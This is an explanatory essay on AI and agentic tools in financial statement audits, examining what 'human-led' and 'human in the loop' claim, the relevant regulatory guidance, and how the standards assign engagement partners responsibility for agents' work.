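# What "human-led" means in audits that use artificial intelligence

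## How an audit works and where AI is now used in it

In a financial statement audit, an outside firm examines the accounts that a company's directors have prepared. The company pays the firm, but the firm must be independent of it. The firm gives a written opinion on whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, which means errors or omissions, accidental or fraudulent, that are large or important enough to influence the people who use the accounts. Those people are mostly shareholders and lenders, who have money at stake but no access to the company's books. Audit firms have used software for decades. They now also use artificial intelligence (AI), including systems that carry out several steps on their own, and firms and regulators describe the resulting audits as "human-led". What people must do for an audit to be human-led depends on what an audit consists of.

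The opinion gives reasonable assurance, which auditing standards define as a high level of assurance but not a guarantee. Auditors usually test only part of what a company records. Some of the largest figures in the accounts are estimates, such as how much of a bank's lending will not be repaid, and an estimate has a plausible range rather than a single right answer. Fraudsters can also forge documents and collude well enough to deceive a competent auditor. So if accounts that received a clean opinion later turn out to be wrong, that does not prove the audit was bad.

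A bad audit does not prove that the accounts were wrong. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) collects the results of its members' inspections every year. Its *Survey of Inspection Findings* (2026) reports that inspectors had at least one finding in 292 of 836 audits of listed companies, or 35%. A finding is a significant deficiency in meeting the auditing standards, and IFIAR cautions that it need not mean the accounts were misstated. The figure may not be representative of audits in general, but it shows that audits already fell short fairly often when they used little AI.

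### One engagement from start to finish

An audit team is traditionally a pyramid. Junior staff, many of them trainees, perform most of the detailed tests and write them up in the working papers, the record of procedures, evidence and conclusions. A manager runs the audit day to day and reviews their work. The engagement partner is the named individual responsible for the audit and its opinion. Audits of listed companies, unlike many smaller audits, also need an engagement quality reviewer from outside the team to evaluate its significant judgements before the firm issues the report.

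Suppose a wholesaler with sales of £100 million and a pre-tax profit of £10 million asks a firm to audit its accounts. The first stage is acceptance. The firm looks into the integrity of the owners and managers, checks that neither it nor its staff have financial ties to the company, and considers whether it has people with the right skills.

In planning, the partner and manager settle the scope, timetable and staffing. They also use their judgement to set materiality, the size above which a misstatement would probably matter to users. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit, which here gives £500,000. The team then works to a lower threshold, say £375,000, so that the small errors it finds and the ones it misses are unlikely to add up to more than £500,000. A much smaller sum can still be material if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a payment to a director.

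Risk assessment comes next. The team studies the business, its systems and its internal controls (the company's own checks, such as a second signature on large payments) to identify where the accounts could be wrong. Revenue is often a concern because managers with a sales target have a motive to record sales early. This assessment guides the rest of the audit. If the team wrongly rates an area as low-risk, it will test that area lightly and may well miss an error there.

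Testing produces most of the audit evidence, the information the auditor uses to reach conclusions. Staff test whether controls operate, inspect documents, write to banks and customers, recalculate figures, and search the ledger for unusual manual entries. Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, which means relevant and reliable. A bank's letter sent straight to the auditor is more reliable than a copy from the client's finance department.

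At the wholesaler, a junior auditor checks a sample of invoices worth £1 million against price lists and finds that the company has recorded £3,000 too much, an error rate of 0.3%. Because the sample represents all £100 million of sales, the same rate gives an estimated overstatement of £300,000. A tool that checked every invoice would add up the actual errors, so no estimate would be needed. But if the auditor doubted that the invoices were genuine, checking more of them in the same way would not resolve that doubt.

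Then the manager and partner evaluate the evidence. Another test found a £250,000 repair bill for work done in December that the company booked in January, which also overstates the year's profit. Together the two items come to £550,000, above materiality. If the company corrects the repair bill, the remaining £300,000 is below materiality, but it is an estimate, and a different sample might have produced a higher one. The partner has to decide whether the margin is wide enough or the team should test more, and whether the overcharging looks like carelessness or fraud.

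This arithmetic is easy, but the judgements around it are hard, and inspection results suggest that human auditors struggle with judgements of this kind. Accounting estimates had the highest rate of findings in IFIAR's survey. Inspectors found problems in 112 of the 498 audits in which they examined estimates, or 22%. The most common specific complaint was that auditors had failed to assess whether management's assumptions were reasonable, including in light of contrary evidence.

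At completion, the team looks at events since the year-end, considers whether the company can stay in business, obtains written statements from management and rereads the accounts as a whole. The quality reviewer must finish the evaluation before the partner signs the opinion. The opinion is unmodified ("clean") if the accounts pass. If the wholesaler refused to correct a material error, the partner would qualify the opinion, or call the accounts as a whole misleading if the problem affected them throughout. If the team could not get the evidence it needed, the partner might decline to give any opinion.

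### Who sets and enforces the rules

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standards, the ISAs, and relies on national bodies to enforce them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes its own standards for audits of listed companies and inspects the firms. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issues British versions of the ISAs and revised those on fraud and going concern in March 2026, according to the US Center for Audit Quality's newsletter (CAQ 2026). The FRC also fines firms for failures, and City AM's *AI-enhanced deception* put the total for the four largest firms at more than £154 million over five years, before discounts. The Canadian Public Accountability Board (CPAB) inspects firms, and its *Technology in the Audit* lists the development, certification and deployment of audit tools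 among the things it examines. IFIAR, a group of 56 such regulators, can survey firms and press them to improve but cannot fine them. Most of its members' jurisdictions require firms to follow ISQM 1, the international standard on firm-wide quality management, which covers the technology that audit teams use.

### Four kinds of tool

Regulators' statistics tend to group very different software under one heading, "automated tools and techniques". The IAASB has concerns about the term, and under its *Technology Catalog of Issues Proposed Actions* (2026) a project team may consider replacing it and writing a definition. The differences between the types of software are easiest to see on a single task, such as checking that each sale in the wholesaler's ledger is supported by an invoice. In one awkward case, the ledger shows a sale of £10,000 but the invoice is for £12,000, because the invoice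 includes 20% value added tax and the ledger entry does not.

Rule-based automation compares the invoice number, customer, date and amount using rules that a person wrote in advance. It reports this pair as a mismatch unless somebody wrote a rule for the tax. It gives the same answer every time, and a reviewer can read the rules.

Predictive machine learning works from examples. A model trained on thousands of pairs that auditors have already matched gives this pair a high score, because many of those examples also had an invoice a fifth larger than the ledger entry. The model outputs a probability or a ranking of the oddest items, and somebody has to choose the score below which a person reviews the item. If auditors matched some of the training pairs wrongly, the model learns from those too.

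Generative AI, which in audit mostly means large language models, produces content in response to a prompt. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) contrasts it with older AI, which solves specific tasks using set rules or patterns in data. A language model can read the invoice, find the tax line and write a sentence explaining the £2,000 difference. It can do the same with scanned letters and contracts that a matching rule could not process. But it can also write an equally fluent sentence about tax when the invoice has no tax line. Firms told the regulator's staff that such false or misleading output was one of their concerns.

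Agentic AI pursues a goal over several steps with some freedom to choose how. An agent told to check whether December's sales are genuine might fetch the ledger, run the rule-based match, give the unmatched items to a language model, look up delivery notes for those still unresolved, draft a request to the client for a missing document, and write a working paper with a proposed conclusion. A person normally decides what to do next with the result from a matching rule, a scoring model or a chatbot, but an agent makes some of those decisions itself. If it accepts an unsigned delivery note as good evidence early on, the mistake can affect the conclusion unless someone corrects it.

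### How much AI audits now contain

In July 2024, audit firms used generative AI very little in audits. The PCAOB's staff had spoken mostly to larger firms, which together audited most of the US stock market by value, and found that they used it mainly for administration and research. Staff at some firms used it to write first drafts of memos and presentations, or to search internal guidance on accounting and auditing. Some firms barred it from audit procedures altogether because they worried about confidential data and unreliable output. Most firms saw potential for using it to plan and perform audits, for instance to summarise legal documents or check that the notes to the accounts were complete.

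Older kinds of automation were already common by then. IFIAR's *Use of technology in audits* (2025) gives the share of responding regulators that frequently saw automated tools in the audit files they inspected:

| Audit area | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Journal entry testing | 86% | 88% |
| Risk assessment | 49% | 55% |
| Substantive procedures (direct tests of balances and transactions) | 51% | 55% |
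| Internal controls testing | 33% | 43% |
| IT applications and security settings | 33% | 39% |

These figures are shares of regulators, not of audits, and they cover every kind of automated tool, including those that don't use AI. In the same report, IFIAR stated that most of its members' inspections had observed "minimal use" of AI or generative AI in audits of public companies. Auditors had trouble even with the simpler tools, and 31% of members reported cases in which auditors had not used a tool as intended. Misreading a tool's results was among the most frequent problems.

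By April 2026, the reported uses of AI went well beyond memos and research. The executive summary of IFIAR's latest technology report, which Japan's Financial Services Agency issued in translation as *監査におけるテクノロジーの活用* (2026), describes firms as increasingly building advanced data analytics, AI and automation into their audit workflows. The uses include assessing risk with predictive analytics or real-time data, detecting unusual or unauthorised transactions, and making work more consistent across engagements. The risks include weak oversight and auditors relying on a tool's output without examining it properly.

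The summary also repeats and somewhat sharpens four recommendations from the year before. Firms should monitor technology through their quality management systems at every level, from the global network down to the engagement team. They should prioritise tools that meet defined, measurable objectives and do most for audit quality, and they should govern how they develop and buy such tools. They should also ensure that auditors keep control of the technology and remain responsible for the judgements. IFIAR now stresses that firms should involve regulators early when a technology could greatly change the nature of audit work.

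The size of the shift is harder to establish. The summary gives no figure for AI use and groups AI with analytics and ordinary automation. In its announcement of the report, IFIAR (2026) says the observations are based on information shared with it and are not a comprehensive assessment. Inspection data also arrive late. About 91% of the results in the 2025 inspection survey concerned company financial years that ended in 2023 or 2024. Regulators' counts will therefore not reflect what firms introduced in 2026 until a year or two later.

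Most of the more recent evidence comes from audit firms. In *Where AI Fits In The Audit Lifecycle*, an audit firm's article on Mondaq, a manager reports that research into accounting principles that used to take a junior an hour now takes minutes, and that staff use AI as a second check on their working papers. The article leaves materiality, the evaluation of management's intentions and the signature to people. Clients are divided on the benefit. Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) describes a survey in which half of the finance leaders said AI had improved their latest audit, though those audits were of 2024 accounts.

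Agents are the newest form of AI in auditing, and claims about them differ widely in scale. The Paypers' *EY launches agentic AI in audit across global and MENA markets* reports that EY has put agentic AI into a platform that covers 160,000 engagements and expects the technology to support all audit activities by 2028. The number of engagements doesn't show how much of each audit the agents perform. KPMG's trial on a company in the UK's FTSE 250 share index is narrower and more informative. It was the first use of AI across all phases of a large UK audit, according to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026). KPMG ran more than 100 agents alongside a conventional audit and did not rely on their work for its opinion. It plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits, but its UK head of audit said that the technology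 was not yet available at the scale needed for thousands of audits, and that few companies had data clean enough for agents to use.

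## What "human-led" and "human in the loop" claim

In KPMG's trial, staff told the agents what to do, gave them data from earlier audits where necessary, checked their work throughout and signed off the results, according to ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*. Firms and regulators usually describe people's role in much less detail, using a phrase such as "human-led" or "human in the loop", which can mean anything from that level of involvement to little more than a signature.

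### Where the phrases come from

An early regulatory use of "human-led" appears in *The use of artificial intelligence in the audit* (2024), by Canada's audit regulator, CPAB. It says auditors "still need to employ a human-led approach" as AI tools spread. CPAB did not define the term, but its expectations give some idea of the meaning. It expects auditors to test the data that goes into a tool, review its output, and be able to explain the tool's purpose and function, and not to rely solely on conclusions that AI generates.

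In CPAB's worked example, an auditor has a tool summarise a revenue contract and compare its terms with the accounting standards. The auditor then checks the extracted terms against the original contract, considers whether other guidance applies, and decides whether to consult a specialist. One person sets the task, checks the result and decides what it means, so the work is human-led whichever of these the term refers to. CPAB had seen few AI tools in audit files at the time. Most of its examples were tools that an auditor uses one request at a time, such as document summarisers and research chatbots, and none were agents.

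A variant appeared in the United States in November 2025, when a PCAOB board member told the board's advisory group that there were questions about how to ensure that audits still had a human in the loop, "or possibly more appropriately, a human-in-the-lead". The speech, PCAOB's *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, gave the speaker's own views and not necessarily the board's. The speaker appears to have been George Botic, the acting chair, because King & Spalding's *PCAOB SEIAG Meeting Highlights* (2025) attributes matching warnings about fraud and scepticism to him. He did not explain what a person in the lead would do that a person in the loop would not. Two days after the meeting, King & Spalding, a law firm, wrote of a "human-in-the-lead" model.

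*Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, published by the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) in March 2026, defines a human in the loop as someone who "directs, authorises or reviews the system's actions or outputs at runtime". "At runtime" means while the system is in use on an audit, so designing and testing it beforehand doesn't count. With an ordinary generative tool, a person prompts each action and reviews it as appropriate. With an agent, the person may set the goal, provide information, and oversee or review the work at specific control points, where the agent waits for a decision.

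Because this definition uses "or", someone who reviews an agent's output is in the loop even if somebody else, or nobody, directed the work. The definition also sets no minimum for skill or effort, but elsewhere in the guidance the FRC says that reviewers need the competence to spot deficient output and should know about automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's answer despite reasons to doubt it.

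Firms have since attached "human-led" to more autonomous systems. In an April 2026 press release, EY (2026) called its new approach "human-led, AI-powered". Paul Goodhew, who leads EY's assurance innovation, called the delivery model "human-led, agent-operated" in comments to the journalist Christopher Alkan (2026) for the accountancy magazine *AB*. Goodhew acknowledges a larger role for AI, with agents operating the audit and people leading it. KPMG's global head of audit innovation told Alkan that the auditor's role was moving from execution to "steering, review and critical assessment".

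CPAB used "human-led" for something auditors must do, while EY uses it to describe a product. Auditors can work out the details of a requirement themselves, but checking whether a product description is accurate requires a definition, and no auditing standard appears to define "human-led" precisely enough for that.

### Four claims in one phrase

In *How CPAs are using AI and why governance is important*, an article from CPABC, the accountants' body in British Columbia, a practitioner says, "The auditor stays in the loop. Judgment stays with the human. Always." These are two separate claims, because an auditor can be in the loop by approving a step without making any judgement that matters to the audit opinion. The phrases "human-led" and "human in the loop" conflate four claims: that a person answers for the result, makes the judgements, directs the work, and reviews the output.

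The easiest claim to establish is that a person answers for the result. The accountancy body ACCA writes in *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* that "the human auditor is always accountable." Richard Moriarty, the FRC's chief executive, similarly says in City AM's *AI will not replace auditors’ judgment, says regulator chief* that the FRC's role is to regulate the people accountable for algorithms, not the algorithms. But a partner who signs an opinion without reading any of the work is still accountable for it, so accountability can't distinguish an audit that people led from one they merely signed.

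A judgement here means a decision on which competent auditors could reasonably differ, such as where to set materiality or whether an estimate is reasonable. CPA Practice Advisor's *How the PCAOB Can Promote Technology Use in Auditing* describes a report on technology and the PCAOB, which recommends that educators stress that judgement and scepticism "must be performed by people, not machines". A person can make the judgements and do nothing else on the list. Suppose a specialist at the audit firm decides whether the wholesaler has set aside enough for bad debts, using evidence that an agent chose and summarised. The specialist never compares the summary with the documents, and somebody else signs the opinion. The specialist has made the judgement, but may have based it on a poor selection of facts.

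Directing the work means deciding what the system should do and its limits. A manager could tell an agent to match December's sales to delivery notes, specify which documents count, and then file the agent's conclusion without reading it. The manager would have directed the test but not reviewed the result. If the agent had to decide whether to accept an unsigned delivery note, the manager wouldn't have made that judgement either.

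Finally, a trainee might compare an agent's summaries with the source documents and correct mistakes. This is a real review, but the trainee had no say in why the agent read those documents, will not decide what they imply for the accounts, and does not sign the opinion.

The four roles overlap somewhat. Choosing what to test requires judgement, and so does rejecting an output in review. Without AI, auditors had little reason to separate the roles, because people did all the work, even when different people directed, performed and reviewed it. An AI agent can take over some roles and not others, so readers need to ask about each one separately.

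### Three invented cases

In the first case, an agent handles the whole receivables section of the audit for the wholesaler with sales of £100 million, whose customers owe it £12 million. The agent picks the balances to test, writes to customers, assesses their replies, and drafts forty pages of working papers, concluding that the figure is fairly stated. The partner reads the summary and signs after ten minutes.

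In the second case, a tool reads the number, date, customer and amount from each of 3,000 invoices. A junior auditor sees each extraction beside an image of the invoice and approves the extractions one by one.

In the third, the partner tells an agent to match all 40,000 of the year's sales to invoices and delivery notes. The agent may pass a sale if the documents are there and the amounts agree to within £50, and it must refer everything else. It passes 39,880 sales and refers 120, and the partner looks only at the 120.

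| Case | A person answers for the result | A person makes the judgements | A person directs the work | A person reviews the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner signs after ten minutes | Yes | In name only | Barely | Superficially |
| Junior approves 3,000 extractions | Yes, the partner | Depends on the rest of the team | Depends on the rest of the team | Yes, every item |
| Partner sees only exceptions | Yes | Partly, through the limits and the exceptions | Yes | Only 0.3% of items |

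A review as short as the partner's ten minutes on the receivables section can be adequate in a conventional audit, because juniors have done the tests and a manager has questioned their work. The partner is then checking judgements that other people have already made. In this audit, the agent, rather than a person, decided which customers to contact and whether to accept an incomplete reply, and ten minutes with a summary is not enough for the partner to form an independent view of either decision.

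"Human-led" is therefore not a fair description of this section, and the partner has not met CPAB's expectation that auditors not rely solely on AI-generated conclusions. The partner is still a human in the loop under the FRC's definition, because reviewing the final output is enough to qualify. Whether that review was adequate is a separate question. If a manager had chosen the balances and gone through the replies, the same ten-minute review could have completed a human-led section.

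The junior who approves 3,000 invoices is literally in the loop. At ten seconds an invoice, the approvals take eight hours and twenty minutes. Even if the junior stays alert throughout, they confirm only that the tool read the invoices correctly, not that the sales were genuine or that the company recorded them in the right year.

So the approvals alone can't make the audit human-led. The description is fair if a manager designed the test and will decide what any mismatches mean, and it would probably still be fair if the junior checked 300 invoices and the tool had a good record. But if an agent designed the test and will draw the conclusion, the junior is in effect checking data entry for the agent, and more approvals would improve the data without giving people more control over the audit.

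The partner who sees only exceptions has the better claim to be leading, despite looking at far fewer items, but that claim depends heavily on the limits. Each of the 39,880 sales that the agent passed could be wrong by up to £50. If every sale were wrong by £50 in the same direction, the errors would total £1,994,000, about four times the wholesaler's materiality of £500,000. This is unlikely, but it shows that the £50 limit is an audit judgement, and a poor one unless somebody also checks the total of the small differences.

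Atul Deshmukh, a partner at the accounting firm KNAV, discusses a similar case in the firm's *Artificial Intelligence in Audit* (2026). A tool sorts all of a company's sales into low-risk and anomalous, and the team then tests almost only the anomalies. Deshmukh wants the team to be able to explain how the tool classified the sales, why it left some out of testing, whether the input data were complete and accurate, and how the model responds when the business changes. If the team can't explain these things, he thinks it has let confidence in an algorithm replace judgement.

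That test seems reasonable when applied to the wholesaler. The partner can fairly call the work human-led if they chose the limits, understand their effect and have someone check a sample of the passed sales, but not if they accepted default settings and never examined any of the 39,880 passed sales. The description is also harder to defend if the agent itself decides what counts as exceptional, because its confident mistakes would never reach the partner.

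The FRC accepts a similar arrangement in one of its examples. A hypothetical firm uses a language model to pick out contracts with a higher risk of misstated revenue. Nobody reviews the classification contract by contract. The auditor considers whether the overall result fits the team's understanding of the company, and the tool refers low-confidence points to a person. But the tool in this example only selects contracts, which people then test in the usual way. At the wholesaler, the agent's matching is the evidence for almost every sale, so an error there does more direct damage.

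### A person who can step in

The partner with 120 exceptions is in the loop for those sales, but is closer to what some people call a human on the loop for the other 39,880. KPMG's *Board oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), written for company directors, explains that a human in the loop approves decisions before they take effect, while a human on the loop monitors the system and steps in when something falls outside set limits. KPMG expects companies to move from pre-approval towards supervision as agents become more reliable, and advises boards to ask whether the escalation triggers are clear and whether anyone has tested the override. The paper is about companies' own use of agents, so it is not evidence of how KPMG audits.

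The two can be told apart by what happens if the person does nothing. An agent that needs approval before it writes to a customer will wait. If a manager instead watches a list of outgoing letters and has a button to stop them, the letters go out unless the manager presses it. An audit file that records only that someone could intervene gives no reason to think anyone did.

The FRC's definition is not entirely clear about such a person. Watching an agent's actions could count as reviewing them at runtime. But the FRC describes human oversight of agents as happening at control points, which occur when the system meets specified criteria, such as when an intermediate result is ready or the agent is about to take a certain action. A manager who has no control points, and only might notice something, does not fit that description well.

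Monitoring can be as effective as pre-approval. A manager who watches the running total of small differences might notice a pattern that the junior with 3,000 separate approvals would miss. Most errors are easier to correct in an audit than in, say, a payment system, because nothing reaches shareholders until the partner signs. Pre-approval matters more for actions that nobody can undo. According to Alkan, EY's agents can already help initiate requests to clients, and a dishonest finance director could learn from a badly timed request which sales the auditors doubt.

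### The charge of vagueness

The name conveys little if all these arrangements can share it. Deshmukh makes this criticism most directly, writing that many firms describe their audits as human-led with a human in the loop, but that the principle "cannot remain a slogan". He asks firms to change how auditors behave, define responsibilities at each stage of the audit, and show visible evidence that partners and teams challenge a tool's output. He was commenting on a recent CPAB publication, but the remark about slogans is best read as KNAV's own, since CPAB's 2024 paper contains neither the word "slogan" nor the phrase "human in the loop".

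Others have made milder or narrower versions of the complaint. The IAASB held eight roundtables in late 2025 with 243 participants, among them auditors, regulators, investors and academics. Its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) reports that stakeholders regarded human-in-the-loop oversight as "non-negotiable". They also wanted more practical clarity about how the quality management standards apply to AI, and raised difficulties such as how to direct, supervise and review work done with these tools. They were asking for help applying the standards rather than attacking the phrase, but it is odd to call oversight non-negotiable while still asking what it requires in practice.

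Marc Welters, who chairs the Dutch association of IT auditors, raised a different problem with Alkan. He argued that as agents become more autonomous, it matters whether the whole process has adequate human oversight, not only whether a single output is reliable. The case of the 3,000 invoices supports his point, since every output had a reviewer but the process might still have had no one in charge. Caseware's *Human-in-the-Loop is Becoming an Assurance Control* goes further and argues that human involvement works as a control only if it is repeatable, has defined triggers, applies across engagements and produces comparable evidence. Caseware sells audit software and would benefit if firms bought systems to do this, but its criteria are more specific than the phrase itself.

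The usual reply is that a principle has to fit many tools and many firms. A rule that a person must check every output would be wasteful for a tool that formats tables, and checking the wholesaler's 40,000 sales at ten seconds each would take more than a hundred hours. A firm could also comply with the rule and still have nobody directing the audit. Detailed rules can also go out of date. The PCAOB explained in the Federal Register (2024) that some of its 2024 amendments on technology-assisted analysis, which do not deal specifically with AI, were principles-based so that they could adapt as technology changed. Participants in the IAASB's roundtables likewise regarded its principles-based standards as resilient.

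The FRC's guidance leaves the nature and extent of human review to professional judgement, but bases that judgement on the risk of deficient output that remains after other safeguards, how far review can reduce that risk, and how much an undetected error would harm the audit. Its two examples need different levels of review, so a single rule would not suit both. When a tool summarises board minutes, an auditor also needs to read the minutes, partly because the hypothetical firm doubts that current models would be consistently good enough without this. The contract tool does not need the same item-by-item check.

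This is a good answer to anyone who wants a fixed amount of review, but Deshmukh mostly wants clear responsibilities. A firm can provide those without any universal rule. For each tool, it can state who sets the task, who decides what the results mean, who checks them and which items nobody checks, and it can revise the statement when the tool changes. The FRC's examples already give much of this information for an imaginary firm, in a few pages each. Flexible principles are therefore compatible with specific descriptions, and the variety of tools isn't a good reason for a firm to offer the phrase without a description.

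The criticism therefore applies more strongly to "human-led" as a public description of an audit than to regulators' guidance. CPAB's paper explains the term with a list of duties, and the FRC defines a human in the loop broadly but also explains what competent review involves. A reader who finds "human-led" in a firm's publicity, without further explanation, can safely infer only that a person is accountable for the opinion, which was equally true before firms used AI.

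The IAASB may provide more detail, but probably not a binding definition. In December 2025 it agreed to develop non-authoritative guidance, such as illustrative examples and answers to common questions, because it can publish and update this faster than a standard. The themes it has mentioned include tool certification, monitoring, and professional scepticism and judgement. Such guidance can show firms how to apply the existing requirements but does not add to them, so a firm could still call its audits human-led without saying which of the four claims it means.

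## Why responsibility stays with the engagement partner, and what that leaves open

Of the four claims in "human-led", the claim that a person answers for the result has the firmest basis in auditing standards. When the FRC issued its AI guidance, its executive director of regulatory standards, Mark Babington, said that "it is people – the firms and responsible individuals – who are accountable for audit quality", as Board Agenda reported. The standards behind that statement also require the engagement partner to take part in the work. But the IAASB wrote them for teams of people, and it is unclear how some of the duties apply when an AI agent does the testing.

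### The partner's duties

The main international standard on the engagement partner's role is ISA 220 (Revised), which the IAASB issued in December 2020. AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised)* (2021) reproduces the international text. Paragraph 9 makes the engagement partner "ultimately responsible, and therefore accountable" for meeting the standard's requirements. Where a requirement uses the words "take responsibility for", the partner may assign the work to suitable team members. The partner must fulfil the other requirements personally but may gather information from colleagues.

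| Paragraph | What the partner must do | Can others do the work? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Be involved enough throughout the audit to judge whether its significant judgements and conclusions are appropriate | No |
| 25 | Determine that the team has sufficient and appropriate resources | No |
| 28 | Take responsibility for appropriate use of those resources | Yes |
| 29 | Take responsibility for direction and supervision of the team and review of its work | Yes |
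| 30 | Determine that this direction, supervision and review suit the engagement and the resources | No |
| 31 | Review the records of significant matters and judgements at appropriate points | No |
| 32 | Determine, by the date of the report, that the evidence is sufficient and appropriate | No |
| 40 | Determine, before dating the report, that their own involvement has been sufficient | No |

Under ISA 220, the partner need not read every working paper (paragraph A91). But paragraph A115 lists signs of too little involvement, such as a late review of the risk assessment, or staff who did not know the objectives of their work. The partner who signed the wholesaler's receivables section after ten minutes with an agent's summary would probably fail the test in paragraph 13. That partner met the FRC's definition of a human in the loop, so ISA 220 requires more of the partner than the definition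 does.

The passages on technology are in the standard's explanatory material, which helps auditors apply the requirements but does not add to them. According to paragraph A63, tools can help auditors analyse large amounts of data and challenge management, but inappropriate use can lead to overreliance. Paragraph A34 lists overreliance on automated tools among the obstacles to professional scepticism, along with tight budgets and deadlines. Paragraph A35 names automation bias, and paragraph A36 suggests remedies for biases in general, such as warning the team, bringing in more experienced people, or reviewing working papers in greater depth where there is a fraud risk. The IAASB therefore recognised the danger before generative AI reached audits, but left the remedy to each team's judgement.

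### The firm's duties

An engagement partner rarely builds or tests the software that the team uses. That is mostly the firm's job under ISQM 1, the standard on firm-wide quality management. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB (2021), publishes a version with its local changes marked. Under paragraph 32(f), the firm must aim to obtain or develop, implement, maintain and use "appropriate technological resources". Paragraph 32(h) extends this to tools from outside suppliers, so a firm that licenses an agent must still establish that it is suitable. The firm must also identify risks to audit quality, respond to them, and adjust when circumstances change (paragraphs 23 to 27). The chief executive, the managing partner or the managing board is ultimately responsible for the firm's whole quality management system (paragraph 20).

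These duties are broad, and what they require depends mostly on what "appropriate" means for a given tool. The FRC gives a little more detail in its *Scalability of ISQM (UK) 1 Information Sheet* (2026). It links reassessing a tool's suitability to changes in the tool or its use, and expects more extensive measures from firms that rely more on emerging technology and update it often. That would seem to include firms that rely on agents built on frequently updated language models.

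ISA 220 ordinarily lets the partner depend on the firm's development and maintenance programmes when the team uses approved technology (paragraph A70), unless experience or other information suggests that the firm's policies will not work on this engagement (paragraph A10). This is sensible, since a partner with ten clients cannot test a language model separately for each one. But it means that much of what the partner knows about a tool comes from the firm, which wants the partner to use it. The firm may not know much either. Board Agenda reports that when the FRC reviewed six big firms in 2025, most had processes to certify automated tools, but none monitored the tools' impact on audit quality.

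The American rules are similar. Under PCAOB's *AS 2101*, the standard on planning, the engagement partner "is responsible for the engagement and its performance". PCAOB's *AS 1000* requires every auditor to exercise due professional care, which means reasonable care and diligence, scepticism, integrity and compliance with the rules (paragraph .09). For the partner, it also includes responsibility for assigning work appropriately to team members and supervising them (paragraph .10). The PCAOB said in the Federal Register (2024) that AS 1000 clarified the partner's duty of care. An official notice reproduced by Justia (2024) links this duty to paragraphs .03 and .04 of AS 1201, the standard on supervision. An American partner who lets an AI agent run unwatched could therefore breach the duty of care, but the specific duty is to supervise people.

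### An agent is a resource, not a colleague

ISA 220 defines the engagement team as the partners and staff on the audit and any other individuals who perform audit procedures (paragraph 12(d)). Those procedures include inspecting documents, recalculating figures and making enquiries. An AI agent can now do some of this work, but it is not an individual. It falls under technological resources, one of three categories in paragraph A59. The other two are human resources and intellectual resources, such as manuals and checklists.

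Suppose the wholesaler's auditors send 2,000 delivery notes to a service centre in another city, where an employee compares them with the sales ledger. That employee belongs to the engagement team under paragraph A18, so somebody has to explain the task to them, supervise them and review their work. The FRC's *ISQM (UK) 1* suggests that firms set out which work such a centre may do and how the partner or a deputy will oversee it. If an agent compares the same 2,000 notes, none of these duties applies to it directly. The partner must instead determine that the agent is an appropriate resource and take responsibility for using it appropriately.

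The requirements on direction, supervision and review of other members' work are relevant only if the team has members besides the partner (paragraph A14). The IAASB evidently had in mind a sole practitioner auditing a small company. Read literally, the exemption also covers the extreme case of a partner who has no staff but runs fifty agents. This partner would still have to be sufficiently involved and obtain sufficient evidence, so the exemption wouldn't allow them to sign unread work. But the detailed supervision duties wouldn't apply in an audit where somebody most needs to watch what the agents do.

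The most natural way to close the gap is to treat an agent's results as the work of the person who uses it. If a junior auditor runs the agent and files its results, the manager and partner must supervise and review them like the rest of the junior's work. This works well when the junior asks a tool to summarise one contract and then reads the contract, but less well as the number of agents grows. KPMG ran more than 100 agents in its trial, and an auditor nominally responsible for dozens of them may know little about what any one did.

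### Supervised like a junior or checked like software

Firms can approach this work in two ways. One is to treat the agent like a new junior. A manager explains the task and its purpose, sets limits, looks at early results, and reviews the finished working papers. The manager gives more attention to risky areas than to routine ones, as paragraph A95 of ISA 220 suggests for people. The advantage is that the review is specific to this client and its documents. If one of the wholesaler's depots never gets signatures on its delivery notes, a manager who knows the business may notice that the agent has misread the notes.

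But some of the reasons for trusting a junior don't carry over to an agent. Paragraph A95 allows lighter supervision of somebody who did the same work last year if little has changed at the client, but an agent with the same name as last year's may run on a different model. A manager can also ask a junior why they accepted an odd document and learn something from the answer. An agent will give a reason too, but it may be a plausible account composed afterwards rather than a record of how the agent decided.

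The other approach is to check the agent like software. The firm tests it before release on documents whose right answers it already knows, controls later changes, and limits which tasks teams may use it for. The engagement team then concentrates on checking that the data and settings are right. This is efficient for a rule-based tool, but an agent's results can vary from one run to the next, so a test mostly gives an error rate, and only for documents like those in the test.

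The choice matters because a manager's small recheck can miss a problem that a firm's larger test would find. Suppose an agent wrongly accepts one in a hundred of the wholesaler's 40,000 sales. A manager who rechecks 50 of the accepted sales has about a 60% chance of finding no errors (0.99 to the power of 50 is about 0.605). A firm that tested the agent on 5,000 documents would expect about 50 errors and would almost certainly notice the problem. If the problem weren't corrected, the agent would wrongly accept about 400 sales. At an average of £2,500 per sale, that is £1 million of revenue without proper support, twice the wholesaler's materiality. Most of those sales might well be genuine, but the auditor would not have the evidence to say so.

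If none of the 5,000 documents in the firm's test resembled the depot's unsigned notes, the error rate at this client could be far above 1%, and only someone looking at the client's own documents would find out. The test also can't establish whether the evidence is enough for this opinion, which paragraph 32 leaves to the partner. A firm therefore needs to test the agent as software and have people review its work on each client. The current standards support both, but they do not specify how much client-level review a good test result can replace.

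### Does accountability put people in charge?

Assurances about AI in auditing often move from the partner's accountability to the idea that people remain in control. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. The partner is liable for the audit.
2. Liability gives the partner a reason to control the work.
3. The partner is able to control it.
4. So the audit is human-led.

The first step is mostly right, but ISA 220 makes the partner accountable for complying with the standard, not liable in court. Who can sue or fine the partner, and for how much, depends on national law and the firm's legal form. The firm is also accountable and often pays. For example, the FRC imposed the fines mentioned earlier on the four largest firms. Still, a partner whose name is on a failed audit can expect unpleasant consequences, and that is enough for the argument.

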